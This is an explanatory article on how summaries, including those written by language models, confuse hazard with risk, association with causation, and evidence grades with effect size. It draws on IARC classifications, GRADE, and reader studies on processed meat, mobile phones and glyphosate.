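# Confusing hazard with risk in machine-written scientific summaries

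## Hazard, risk, causation and strength of evidence: what each claim says

A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances. A risk is the probability of a given harm, at a given exposure, in a given population. Toxicologists and regulators distinguish the two because the same hazard can pose a large risk or almost none. Bleach is equally corrosive on a locked shelf and in a toddler's hand, but it is likely to hurt someone only when the toddler has it. In everyday English, people use the two words more or less interchangeably, and scientific bodies have sometimes done the same.

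The difference matters for artificial intelligence because many people now read science through summaries that language models write. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next small piece of text. To summarise a paper, it takes in the paper and the user's request, then generates the summary piece by piece, picking each piece according to its estimated probability given everything before it.

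That procedure doesn't guarantee that the summary will make the same kind of claim as the paper. The summary may turn a statement about what a chemical can do into one about what it is likely to do, while keeping all the technical terms. No published study appears to have measured this error directly. Researchers have mostly measured related errors, such as presenting a statistical link as a cause or dropping a cautious "may". Checking for any of these errors requires knowing what kind of claim is in the source text (the paper, abstract or report being summarized).

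### Seven kinds of statement about one food

Processed meat is a useful example because the official documents about it contain all four kinds of claim. In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), announced that processed meat such as bacon, ham and sausages causes colorectal cancer. Most of the figures below come from the questions and answers that WHO published the same day, *Cancer* (2015).

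| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can cause the harm under some circumstances | Processed meat can cause colorectal cancer. |
| Risk | The probability of a given harm at a given exposure in a given population | Of 100 Americans who eat 50 g of processed meat every day, about 5.3 will develop colorectal cancer during their lives. |
| Dose-response | How the probability or severity of harm changes with the amount of exposure | The more processed meat people eat, the higher their risk of colorectal cancer. |
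| Association | A statistical link, which does not by itself show that one thing causes the other | People who eat more processed meat get colorectal cancer more often. |
| Causation | One thing produces the other | Some people get colorectal cancer because they eat processed meat. |
| Effect size | How much difference the exposure makes | Each 50 g eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. |
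| Evidence grade | A formal rating of how much confidence the evidence deserves | IARC places processed meat in Group 1. |

A statement about harm usually makes one of five types of claim: hazard, risk, association, causation or evidence grade. The claim may also include two quantities, dose-response and effect size.

A hazard claim is a causal claim that leaves out how much exposure the harm takes and how often the harm follows. A claim of association is weaker, because chance, bias or confounding can also produce a statistical link. Bias can arise, for instance, when people with cancer remember their diets differently from people without it. Confounding occurs when another factor, such as smoking, is more common among people who eat a lot of meat. Epidemiologists have to rule out all three with reasonable confidence before they can call the link causal.

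WHO was careful to say that red meat had not yet been established as a cause of cancer. It estimated that each 100 g eaten daily would raise the risk of colorectal cancer by 17% if the association proved to be causal. The same condition applies to its estimate of 50,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in red meat. A summary that repeats both figures correctly but omits the condition turns a conditional claim into a causal one.

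Many medical papers report a "hazard ratio", a term that can mislead because it does not refer to hazard in the toxicologist's sense. A hazard ratio is an effect size that compares the rate at which an event occurs in two groups over time. *Association between red and processed meat consumption and colorectal cancer risk*, for example, reports a pooled hazard ratio of 1.19 for processed meat, based on data from 55 cohorts (groups of people followed over time to record who falls ill). A ratio of 1.19 from observational studies does not by itself establish that a hazard exists.

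### Four steps from hazard to risk

Getting from a hazard to a risk takes further work, which assessors usually divide into four steps. Pekmezci, Sipahi and Başaran (2025), in *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures*, describe them for chemicals in food:

1. **Hazard identification.** Assessors gather the human and animal data and ask whether the agent can cause harm, and what harm.
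2. **Dose-response assessment**, also known as hazard characterisation. They ask how much it takes. Often they look for the highest dose that did no observable harm to animals and divide it by a safety factor, commonly 100, to get an acceptable daily intake for people.
3. **Exposure assessment.** They estimate how much people actually take in, multiplying the amount of food eaten by the concentration of the chemical in it, and usually dividing by body weight.
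4. **Risk characterisation.** They combine the second and third steps to judge the risk to that population.

Suppose a substance damages rats' livers at higher doses but does no observable harm at 50 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing that dose by 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 mg per kilogram. Suppose also that a 60 kg adult eats 200 g a day of a food that contains 3 mg of the substance per kilogram. The adult takes in 0.6 mg a day, or 0.01 mg per kilogram of body weight, which is one fiftieth of the acceptable intake. An assessor would report a low risk, even though the substance would still be a liver hazard.

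The result in this example is a ratio between an intake and a limit, not a probability, although people routinely describe such results in terms of risk. For carcinogens that damage DNA, assessors do not set an acceptable intake, since in theory no dose carries zero risk. They may instead calculate a margin of exposure, the ratio between a dose with a known effect and the dose people get, or model the carcinogen's potency.

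In *Principles of Food Safety and Toxicological Risk Assessment*, Rivera‐González, Petrick and colleagues (2026) treat dose as central. They trace the principle to the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus, who held that the dose alone makes a thing a poison, and they object to messages that present a product as hazardous merely because a laboratory can detect some chemical in it. All of them work for food companies, whose products benefit from that argument. The principle is ordinary toxicology, but it has limits. Rivera‐González and colleagues make an exception for microbes, because they multiply, so the presence of a pathogen can be enough to justify action. Pekmezci and colleagues add that some chemicals may have biological effects even at low exposures, a finding that toxicologists still debate.

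### What the IARC groups rank

IARC works almost entirely in the first of the four steps. Its method is set out in a Preamble adopted in 2019 and printed in volumes such as *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025). The Preamble defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. IARC identifies hazards even where the risks look low, because low exposures may be widespread and exposure in many populations has not been measured. Its expert working groups may estimate how cancer rates rise with exposure within the range of the available data, but they do not extrapolate to lower doses or from animals to humans.

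Until 2019, the title of IARC's series used the phrase "evaluation of carcinogenic risks", which IARC then changed to "identification of carcinogenic hazards". Anyone summarising an older volume will therefore see the word "risks" on the cover of a document about hazards.

A working group weighs studies of cancer in humans and in animals, along with mechanistic evidence about how the agent acts on cells. The group calls the evidence in humans "sufficient" when it considers a causal association established and has ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It calls that evidence "limited" when a causal interpretation is credible but it could not rule out those alternatives with reasonable confidence. The group then assigns the agent to one of four categories. The counts here come from the 2026 version of IARC's online database.

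- **Group 1, carcinogenic to humans (135 agents).** Sufficient evidence in humans is enough. An agent can also qualify through sufficient evidence in animals together with strong evidence, from exposed people, that it has the key characteristics of carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system.
- **Group 2A, probably carcinogenic (98 agents).** Generally the agent must meet two of three conditions: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. At least one of the two has to involve exposed people or human cells or tissues.
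- **Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic (329 agents).** Generally the agent meets only one of those conditions.
- **Group 3, not classifiable (498 agents).** This takes in nearly everything else. It is not a finding of safety, and often means that large gaps in the research remain.

The size of the danger is not a criterion in these rules. IARC states that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance, and that "strong", when applied to mechanistic evidence, does not refer to potency. IARC therefore puts a weak carcinogen with excellent evidence in Group 1, and may put a potent one in Group 3 if hardly anyone has studied it.

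The groups also reflect a committee's judgement. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) reports in *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication* that 15 of the 22 experts voted to put processed meat in Group 1, while the other seven abstained or preferred another category.

Source texts can list outdated classification groups. Sandman's article, which he drafted in 2015, includes a Group 4 for agents that are probably not carcinogenic, but the 2019 Preamble has no such group. *Mind the uncertainties*, a Swedish survey paper by Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues published in November 2026, still includes Group 4, next to a correct warning that the classification does not indicate the level of risk. A faithful summary of that passage would repeat the mistake.

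### GRADE rates something else

Writers of systematic reviews and clinical guidelines grade evidence with a different system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, "high" means a lot of confidence that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and "moderate" means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate. "Low" means that the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and "very low" means that it probably is.

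*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out different wording for each level of certainty. A treatment "improves" an outcome when the evidence is high certainty, "likely improves" it at moderate certainty, and "may improve" it at low certainty. At very low certainty, writers state that they are very uncertain. "Likely" and "may" are hedges, words that lower the certainty a sentence expresses. An editor might cut them for brevity, but cutting "may" from a GRADE sentence raises the claim two levels, from low to high certainty.

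A GRADE level describes how certain reviewers are about a particular claim. They choose a threshold, either no effect or the smallest effect that patients would care about, and rate their confidence that the true effect lies on one side of it. Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range within which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If reviewers ask whether the drugs reduce deaths at all, they have no reason to lower the certainty for imprecision, because the whole interval is on the side of benefit. If they ask whether the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, so they lower the certainty by one level. They would not lower it if the threshold were 5 per 1,000. Because the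 same trials can receive different grades for different claims, a summary that reports "moderate certainty" without stating the claim is incomplete.

GRADE also treats study designs differently from IARC. In Core GRADE, randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies start at low certainty. IARC can place an agent in its top category from observational studies alone. For most suspected carcinogens it has little choice but to rely on them, because it would be unethical to randomly assign people to decades of exposure to a substance such as asbestos.

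The two systems have consequently given processed meat grades that look contradictory. In 2015, IARC found sufficient evidence that it causes colorectal cancer. In *Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption* (2019), a guideline panel suggested that adults continue eating processed meat as they do now, and labelled this a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. The grades differ partly because IARC asked whether processed meat can cause cancer, while the panel was advising people on what to eat, and partly because the two groups disagree about how much to trust observational studies.

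GRADE's users also disagree about whether observational studies should start at low certainty. *Occupational Benzene Exposure and Risk of Male Genital Cancers* applies the system but cautions that a low starting point may undervalue these studies where trials are not feasible. *Leisure-time and occupational physical activity and risk of cardiovascular disease incidence* uses an updated version, with a separate tool for judging bias, in which observational studies start at high certainty. A reader who sees "low certainty" therefore needs to know which version of GRADE the review used.

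Reviewers can also rate up the certainty of observational evidence. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) allows this for well-conducted studies when the effect is large, and *Impact of maternal reproductive factors on cancer risks of offspring* gives smoking and lung cancer as a case where such evidence can reach moderate or even high certainty. A GRADE level can therefore depend on effect size, but readers cannot infer the size of an effect from the level, because a trivial effect can have high certainty if the trials are big enough.

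GRADE also judges the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence, so a "weak recommendation" in a guideline does not mean the evidence is weak. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for lung cancer. High-quality evidence shows that this extends life by a few months, but a panel might still recommend it only weakly because of the added harm and burden.

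### How bad, and how sure

Sandman reduces most of this to two questions: "How bad is it?" and "How sure are you?" An IARC group covers only the second. The number most often quoted about processed meat, 18%, concerns the first, and it means little without a baseline.

The 18% is a relative increase. To turn it into an absolute risk, one multiplies the baseline risk by the relative risk:

absolute risk with exposure = baseline risk × relative risk

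Sandman puts the lifetime risk of colorectal cancer in the United States at about 4.5%. Multiplying that by the relative risk of 1.18 gives 5.3%, so eating 50 g of processed meat every day would add about 0.8 percentage points, or 8 cases per 1,000 people. With a baseline of 5 in 100, the risk would rise to 5.9 in 100. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 1.10 to 1.28, so on the American baseline the increase could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.3 points.

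This calculation is rough. The 4.5% is an average that includes people who eat processed meat, so the baseline for someone who eats none should be a little lower. The calculation also assumes that processed meat causes the whole 18% increase. It gives little information about other doses. Sandman objects that "18% per 50 g" suggests risk rises in a straight line from a dose of zero, which goes beyond the evidence, and WHO acknowledged that the data could not show whether a safe level exists.

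In any field, relative figures mislead without a baseline. Guyatt and colleagues point out that a treatment that halves a risk might lower it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%.

Tobacco smoking has the same Group 1 label, but by Sandman's figures it raises the lifetime risk of lung cancer by 1,500% to 3,000%, to between 16 and 31 times the baseline. If a cancer affects 1 in 100 people without the exposure, an 18% increase would bring that to 1.18 in 100, while an increase on the scale of smoking would bring it to between 16 and 31 in 100.

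There is a similar gap in deaths. WHO cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about 1 million from tobacco, 600,000 from alcohol and more than 200,000 from air pollution. These totals depend on both the risk to each person and the number of people exposed, so a risk that is small for one diner can still cause enough deaths to concern a health ministry.

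A summary can easily omit the dose. *Dietary factors and colorectal cancer risk in Asian populations* reports that high consumption of processed meat was also associated with an 18% higher risk of colorectal cancer, but its highest intake categories ranged from only 8.5 to 23 g a day. "Processed meat raises the risk by 18%" would fit both this result and the earlier figure, although the amounts differ by a factor of roughly two to six.

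Sandman goes further and accuses IARC of writing its 2015 news release to be misunderstood. The release gave the 18% figure without a baseline and left the comparison with smoking to a separate page of questions and answers. He offers no direct evidence of intent. He also concedes that he found no news story that got the key facts flatly wrong, and that many of the longer ones compared the risk with smoking. His more useful point is that accurate sentences can add up to a false impression. For example, a short Voice of America story repeated the 34,000 deaths but left out the figures for tobacco and alcohol, along with the part of an IARC official's statement that described the individual risk as small. Sandman expects readers of such stories to conclude that the danger is large. Experimenters have tested this kind of inference with statements about processed meat and mobile phones.

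Sandman more often complains of the reverse confusion, in which a warning makes a severe possibility sound likely, as when enthusiasts for pandemic preparedness implied in 2007 that a disastrous bird flu pandemic was imminent. He grants that the size of an effect and the strength of the evidence for it are not entirely independent, since bigger effects are easier to detect and so tend to have better evidence.

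Causal language can also be too strong or too weak. PBS quoted two headlines about the 2015 announcement. The *New York Times* wrote that a WHO report "links" some cancers with processed or red meat, while NPR wrote that processed red meats "cause" cancer. "Links" suits red meat, for which IARC had only limited evidence in humans, but it understates the working group's conclusion about processed meat.

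Understatement may be the harder error to spot, because it sounds responsible. A hazard classification still holds when a risk assessment is reassuring, and substances often have both. The sweetener aspartame, for example, is in Group 2B, while WHO accepts a daily intake of up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. The table lists the main confusions in both directions.

| Confusion | The source text has | The summary has | What went wrong |
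|---|---|---|---|
| Taking hazard for risk | Processed meat can cause colorectal cancer. | People who eat processed meat are likely to get colorectal cancer. | The summary adds a probability that the source never gave. |
| Taking "low risk at this exposure" for "not a hazard" | At current intakes, the substance poses little risk. | The substance is harmless. | The source covered only current intakes. |
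| Taking an evidence grade for magnitude | Processed meat and tobacco are both in Group 1. | Processed meat is as dangerous as tobacco. | Certainty that a danger exists became the size of the danger. |
| Taking magnitude for an evidence grade | The estimated increase in risk is small. | The evidence for an increase is weak. | A small effect can have strong evidence. |
| Dropping the dose | Each 50 g eaten daily raises the risk by about 18%. | Processed meat raises the risk by 18%. | The figure no longer applies to any particular amount. |
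| Taking relative risk for absolute risk | The risk rises by 18%, from 4.5% to 5.3%. | Eaters of processed meat have an 18% chance of cancer. | The baseline disappeared. |
| Taking association for causation | Studies associate red meat with colorectal cancer. | Red meat causes colorectal cancer. | Chance, bias and confounding remain possible. |
| Taking causation for association | Processed meat causes colorectal cancer. | Some studies link processed meat to colorectal cancer. | The summary withdraws a conclusion that the experts had reached. |
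| Taking missing evidence for safety | The agent is in Group 3, not classifiable. | The agent does not cause cancer. | Group 3 often reflects gaps in the research. |

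## How readers understand statements about hazard and risk

Writers can introduce the confusions in that table, but so can readers, by mistaking a correct statement about a hazard for one about a risk. If readers often do this, a summary that accurately repeats its source could still mislead them.

*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2021), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, found little research on how readers understand statements about hazard and risk.

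### What people do with the two words

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) ran an early online experiment as part of a project that began in 2005. BfR's *Evaluation on communication about the differences between "hazard" and "risk"* (2009) reports that the respondents were users of the institute's website and that the distinction hardly mattered to them unless someone drew their attention to it. Maxim and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same experiment, report that more than 80% drew no distinction. They attribute this to a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of ability, because people could tell the two apart once they had an explanation. Visitors to a risk agency's website are probably more interested in the subject than most people, so a random sample might have done worse.

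A German result may not carry over to English. Löfstedt, whose case studies Maxim and colleagues summarise, argues that English separates "hazard" from "risk" clearly, while German, Dutch and Swedish do not. The English distinction may not help readers much, though. In a small experiment by Young and colleagues, undergraduates treated "hazardous", "risky" and "dangerous" as synonyms. Oyarzabal and Rowe found that fewer than a third of the food industry professionals taking a course in hazard analysis could define "hazard" and "risk" correctly at the start. The professionals' improvement after the training was self-assessed.

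Jansen and colleagues found a more encouraging result, perhaps because they asked about the idea and not just the vocabulary. A large majority of their respondents agreed that exposure determines whether a chemical poses a risk. However, a significant proportion also agreed that all chemical substances are equally harmful, which is hard to reconcile with the first answer. In later interviews, many participants distinguished between exposures by amount, frequency and duration, but participants still tended to sort chemicals into safe and dangerous. People can evidently know that the dose matters without applying that knowledge when they read that something is carcinogenic.

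Readers do not always overreact to statements about a hazard. Vandermoere studied people living on polluted soil and found only a weak correlation between their perceptions of the hazard and of the risk. The experts' assessment had made residents aware of the hazard, but they collectively did not believe there was a risk, because they thought too little was known to support that conclusion.

### Experiments with mobile phones

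In 2011 IARC classified radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, the radiation that mobile phones emit, as possibly carcinogenic to humans (Group 2B). Researchers could use its press release to test how readers understand a real hazard statement.

In *Framing effects in risk communication messages*, Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020) divided online survey participants into three groups. One group read the original press release. The second read it with added passages that presented it as a completed risk assessment, and the third read it with added passages that presented it as only a hazard identification.

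The hazard passages reduced the number of people who took the release for a risk assessment, but the risk passages did not increase it. Maxim and colleagues report that most people read the text as a risk assessment whichever version they saw, so there may have been few readers left to persuade. The groups did not differ in how risky they thought phones were.

Maxim and colleagues relay three explanations for the weak effect of the hazard passages:

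- **The wording was ambiguous.** The hazard version still used the word "risk" often.
- **Readers took a shortcut.** They may simply treat a hazard as a risk, so that "possibly carcinogenic" means phones cause cancer, whatever the exposure.
- **Readers lacked background.** The distinction may make sense only to people who already know a little about risk assessment, and most people don't.

These explanations would call for different remedies. An editor can delete the word "risk", but that would do little for a reader who relies on the shortcut, and a reader without the background would need a longer explanation. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because the hazard version kept the ambiguous word.

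Readers' interpretation of the release predicted perceived risk much better than the version they read. In all three groups, people who believed that IARC had carried out a hazard identification saw less risk and were less convinced that phones increase cancer risk. Freudenstein and colleagues recommend helping the public to tell hazards from risks, but this result doesn't establish that doing so would calm people. The causation could run the other way, with people who already fear phones being quicker to read the release as confirmation. Maxim and colleagues introduce this experiment as evidence that framing can strongly affect perceived risk, but the researchers varied the framing and found that it made no difference to perceived risk.

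In a follow-up study, *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers extend the claim to other sources of radiation. They randomly assigned 629 people to read an excerpt from the press release, the excerpt with an explanation, or a rewritten text. Both new versions stressed that the possible cancer risk concerned only mobile phones. That restriction matters because, according to *Exposure Knowledge and Risk Perception of RF EMF*, IARC judged the evidence on base stations (the masts that phones connect to) inadequate, and typical exposure from a base station is several orders of magnitude lower than from a phone.

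The explanations made no measurable difference. After reading, all three groups rated every source as riskier than before, including base stations and high-voltage power lines. Every group read some version of the release, so part of the rise could have come from answering the same questions twice. Still, the result suggests that adding a sentence of clarification may not fix the problem.

*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) examines a related question, how readers react to statements of uncertainty. In three experiments, a total of 344 German students read a short text after a lecture and answered questions on seven-point scales.

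The first experiment tested a statement about a hazard with 109 students. Some read that phone radiation can cause headaches, and others read that it is likely to, with an explanation that the effect was unproven. The hedge did not significantly change how large the students thought the risk was, but it lowered average ratings of the information's clarity from about 5.9 to 4.7 and raised doubts about the experts' competence from about 4.0 to 4.9. Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that lay readers may not distinguish between a likely effect and a confirmed one. If so, the hedge reduced the experts' credibility without conveying the uncertainty. Cutting it would have made the text clearer to readers but overstated the evidence.

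In the second experiment, 113 students read about the size of a risk. Those who read that power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia worldwide responded much like those who read that the figure was between 100 and 2,400. They may have paid attention mainly to the worst case. In the third experiment, 122 students read about exposure limits for phones. Admitting that the limits might not protect against unproven long-term harm increased fear somewhat but did not reduce trust in the limits.

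Only about 30 people read each version of each text, so these experiments could easily have missed moderate effects. They were also about how to word uncertainty and did not test whether students could tell a hazard from a risk.

### What surveys can add

Surveys reach more representative groups, but their questions usually don't distinguish hazard from risk. In April 2024, Brynskog and colleagues asked 1,520 Swedish adults whether various things "increase the risk of developing cancer". Respondents could answer yes, no or don't know. The table compares some of the answers, weighted to match the Swedish population, with IARC's classifications.

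| Item in the survey | Related IARC classification | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt food | Acrylamide, which forms in starchy food at high heat, is in Group 2A; benzo[a]pyrene, found in charred food, is in Group 1 | 50.4% |
| Artificial sweeteners | Aspartame is in Group 2B | 45.3% |
| Mobile phone use | Radiofrequency fields are in Group 2B | 17.4% |
| Coffee | Group 3 | 5.5% |

A "yes" could mean several things. Someone who knows about acrylamide but expects burnt toast to make no noticeable difference to their health would have to answer yes, and so would someone who expects the toast to give them cancer. Respondents with a college or university education were more likely to say yes to burnt food (56.2%) than the others (46.7%). The list also included well-known causes of cancer such as smoking, and Brynskog and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people more likely to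 say yes.

A French survey in 2021 used wording closer to a hazard claim. *Is Diet Perceived as a Cancer Risk Factor?* reports that 74.1% of 4,938 respondents correctly thought that frequent consumption of processed meats "can increase" cancer risk. A larger share, 88.2%, said the same of ultra-processed food, a much broader category for which the evidence is less settled. Neither figure shows whether respondents thought the increase was large or small.

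### From beliefs to decisions

None of these researchers observed anyone making a decision. Participants in the experiments rated risks shortly after reading a text they were given, with nothing at stake. It is unknown whether they later used their phones less. Brynskog and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not ask respondents whether they had done anything to reduce their exposure, or how strongly they held their views.

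Another weakness of the rating scales is that they have no correct answer. If a reader rates the danger of phones at 5 out of 7, the researchers can't tell whether that is an overestimate. They could instead ask how many extra cases of cancer the reader would expect among 1,000 people with a given exposure. For processed meat, at least, they could compare the answers with an existing estimate.

Researchers have apparently not tested how readers understand statements about hazard and risk, although one paper on processed meat could be mistaken for such a test. In *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption*, Zec, Minto and colleagues (2019) argue that the average consumer probably took IARC's 2015 announcement to mean that processed meat is as dangerous as smoking. Their guess is plausible, but they didn't test it on readers and instead simulated what might follow if people ate less processed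 meat.

In the simulation, a 15% fall in the number of heavy consumers in ten European countries prevented about 2,087 cases of colorectal cancer a year. If the industry lost 1% of its jobs, about 272 people would die as a result over four years. Zec and colleagues assumed both the change in diet and the job losses, basing the job losses on cases such as tobacco taxation in China. The simulation therefore does not show how many people misread the announcement or how they responded.

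They do cite one real change in behaviour, a 17% fall in UK beef consumption in 1996 after warnings about BSE ("mad cow disease") and a fatal brain disease in humans. The fall shows that people change what they eat after a scare, but not that they confused hazard with risk. Some shoppers may have understood that the risk was small or unknown, and switched to chicken because that was easy.

### Experts who know the difference

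Lack of knowledge does not explain all of the confusion between hazard and risk. Scheer and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 53 experts from German public authorities, businesses, and environmental and consumer organisations. According to Maxim and colleagues' summary of the study, these experts knew well that the terms differ but seemed to use them strategically, and their ambiguous use of the terms went together with a belief that the audience knew little.

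Scheer and colleagues divide the problem into four parts. The semantic part is that people swap words such as "hazard", "risk" and "danger". The conceptual part comes from different ways of thinking about harm. Authorities focused on the damage alone, businesses tended to weigh damage against benefits, and environmental and consumer groups gave more weight to how people perceive a risk. The strategic part is that people choose a term to change attitudes or influence a decision. The fourth part is control, since the choice of term can affect what regulators are expected to do.

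BfR's *"Risk" or "hazard"?* (2010) describes similar findings, probably from the same research. In some cases, organisations chose their terms deliberately to make a risk look small or large. A press release from a trade association or a campaign group may therefore already have swapped one term for the other, and a faithful summary will repeat the swap.

### Glyphosate and the dispute over IARC's labels

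In 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. This caused confusion because other parts of WHO had assessed the same chemical and found it safe. WHO responded with a set of questions and answers, which the website Genetic Literacy Project excerpted in *Glyphosate carcinogenic?*. The website is not neutral, since it has also published an opinion piece that calls the herbicide safe, but the excerpt sets out WHO's explanation.

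WHO explained that IARC had only identified a hazard. A separate expert body, which WHO runs jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, assesses the risk from pesticide residues in food. It establishes a safe intake, which authorities use to set the maximum residue allowed in food. On this account, glyphosate could be capable of causing cancer, and the residues in food could still be too small to cause harm.

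The difference between hazard and risk may explain only part of the conflict over glyphosate. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, WHO had earlier declared glyphosate both safe and "not a human carcinogen". If that paraphrase is accurate, WHO bodies had disagreed about the hazard itself, and a summary that attributes the whole dispute to a misunderstanding about terms would hide a scientific disagreement.

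Critics blame IARC for the confusion between hazard and risk. In *IARC's Precautionary Science* (2026), the lawyer Nathan Schachtman argues that IARC fails to explain the distinction clearly, and that regulators, courts and the public therefore treat its classifications as evidence of real-world danger. He also objects to the word "probably", which people usually take to mean more likely than not, although IARC attaches no number to it. In the foreword, Richard Williams complains that the word "hazard" itself suggests that something dangerous has been found. He says that nobody regulates pencils on the basis that a trained assassin could kill someone with one.

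Both men have interests in the matter. Schachtman describes his career of more than 40 years as making courtrooms safer for companies that mine, manufacture and market, and he complains that IARC's classifications generate lawsuits. He is a director of the Center for Truth in Science, whose board Williams chaired for six years. Their publisher, the Washington Legal Foundation, promotes free enterprise and limited government. Williams also wrongly writes that IARC admits it finds only that things are linked to cancer, not that they cause it. IARC has concluded that processed meat, for example, causes cancer.

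IARC maintains that it identifies hazards and says so. Its Preamble defines both hazard and risk, and *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* was already using the same definition of a hazard in 2004. But IARC kept the word "risks" in the title of its series until 2019, and few people who read a press release go on to read the Preamble.

The critics are right that IARC could have been clearer. In the 2020 phone experiment, adding a few passages to the release reduced the number of people who mistook it for a risk assessment. It is less clear that IARC's labels cause the public's fears. Aspartame and phone radiation have the same label, but Swedes were more than twice as likely to suspect sweeteners as phones. Brynskog and colleagues also cite an Australian study in which 59.8% of respondents, surveyed in 2007 and 2008, before IARC had classified phone radiation,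 thought mobile phones caused cancer. These surveys covered different populations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people form such beliefs independently of IARC's labels.

### What this means for summaries

Suppose a language model summarises the phone press release in one sentence: "IARC has classified the radiofrequency fields from mobile phones as possibly carcinogenic to humans." Every word is correct, but the phone experiments suggest that many readers would take the sentence as an assessment of how dangerous their phones are, and that some would also apply it to nearby phone masts. Checking the summary word by word against the source text would not reveal the problem.

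The obvious remedy is to add that the classification describes a hazard and does not measure a risk. That would probably help some readers identify the kind of claim, though the experiments give little reason to expect it to change how worried they are. The sentence is still worth adding because a summary should represent its source correctly, whether or not it reassures anyone. It should not rely on the word "hazard" alone, since most readers will not know the technical meaning. "This does not tell us how likely phones are to cause cancer" would be easier to understand.

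Maxim and colleagues report that Wiedemann and colleagues, after their online experiment, advised communicators to give information about the risk as well as the hazard, and to use comparisons. For processed meat, a summary could give the absolute increase in risk at a stated daily amount. For many other agents, the source text has no such figure, and a model that supplied one from elsewhere would be adding a claim that is not in the source. In those cases, the summary can state that the source contains no estimate of the risk.

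## What has been tested on hazard and risk in machine-written text

No published study appears to have measured how often language models turn a hazard classification into a claim that harm is likely when they summarise it. A direct test would give a model a text about an agent's capacity to cause harm, ask for a summary, and score whether the summary presents the harm as likely. Researchers have instead tested models on IARC groups, toxicology exams, safe doses and words such as "rare", and have audited the health advice that chatbots give.

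Audits of machine-written health information have covered some subjects where hazard and risk can be confused. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) describes an audit of 250 answers from five chatbots, which mostly answered with confidence and few caveats. The questions included "Does 5G cause cancer?" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which a chatbot could easily answer by treating IARC's "possibly carcinogenic" label as a risk estimate. However, the auditors rated how problematic the answers were, not what kind of claim they made. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) covers the summaries Google places above its search results and records cruder errors than confusing hazard with risk, such as dangerous advice for people with cancer or liver disease.

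The closest thing to direct evidence is a single published answer about whether glyphosate is harmful. It appears in *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), which describes a research tool that uses Anthropic's model Claude to answer questions about documents from the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries. The answer describes IARC's label as a hazard classification and the findings from studies of exposed people as associations, and concludes that these and the evidence on mechanisms "fall short of a settled causal finding". It adds that a plausible mechanism does not establish harm at real-world exposures.

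The example shows that a model can distinguish these claims at least once. Akselrad and Proctor chose it to illustrate something else, the tags that mark each statement's source. Their tool also has thirty standing instructions, including one to classify every analytical claim as direct, circumstantial or interpretive. Someone who pastes a press release into an ordinary chatbot gets neither the tags nor these instructions.

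Even this careful answer quotes a memo in which Monsanto, glyphosate's manufacturer, described IARC's finding as a "risk" limited to non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The answer treats the memo as a plain record of the finding, but IARC had identified a hazard. A script checks every quotation against the original document, but it would not catch this error because the quotation is accurate. The answer also gives a pooled relative risk of 1.3 without a baseline or an amount of exposure.

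### Labels, words and numbers

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could name the group IARC had assigned to an agent, using a benchmark built from 1,053 agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 66.9% right when it answered immediately and 62.4% when it generated some reasoning first. Nearly half of the agents on IARC's current list are in Group 3, so a model that always answered "Group 3" would score about 47%.

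The model tended to overrate the evidence, by an average of 15.6% without reasoning and 35.6% with a modest amount of reasoning. These percentages depend on treating the groups as steps on a single scale of confidence, which is awkward for Group 3 ("not classifiable"). They also measure how far the model overrated the evidence, which is a different error from presenting a hazard as a risk.

It is also unclear how much a guessing test can reveal about summaries, because a model summarising an IARC announcement has the correct group in front of it. Lacombe and colleagues ran a similar test on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' stated confidence 48.7% of the time from memory and 89.3% of the time with a web search. The search may have found the original sentences with their labels attached. Either way, errors of recall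 largely disappeared once the model had the evidence, which a summariser already has. Lacombe and colleagues did not test how a model uses the label when it writes a paragraph, and they leave free-form text to future work.

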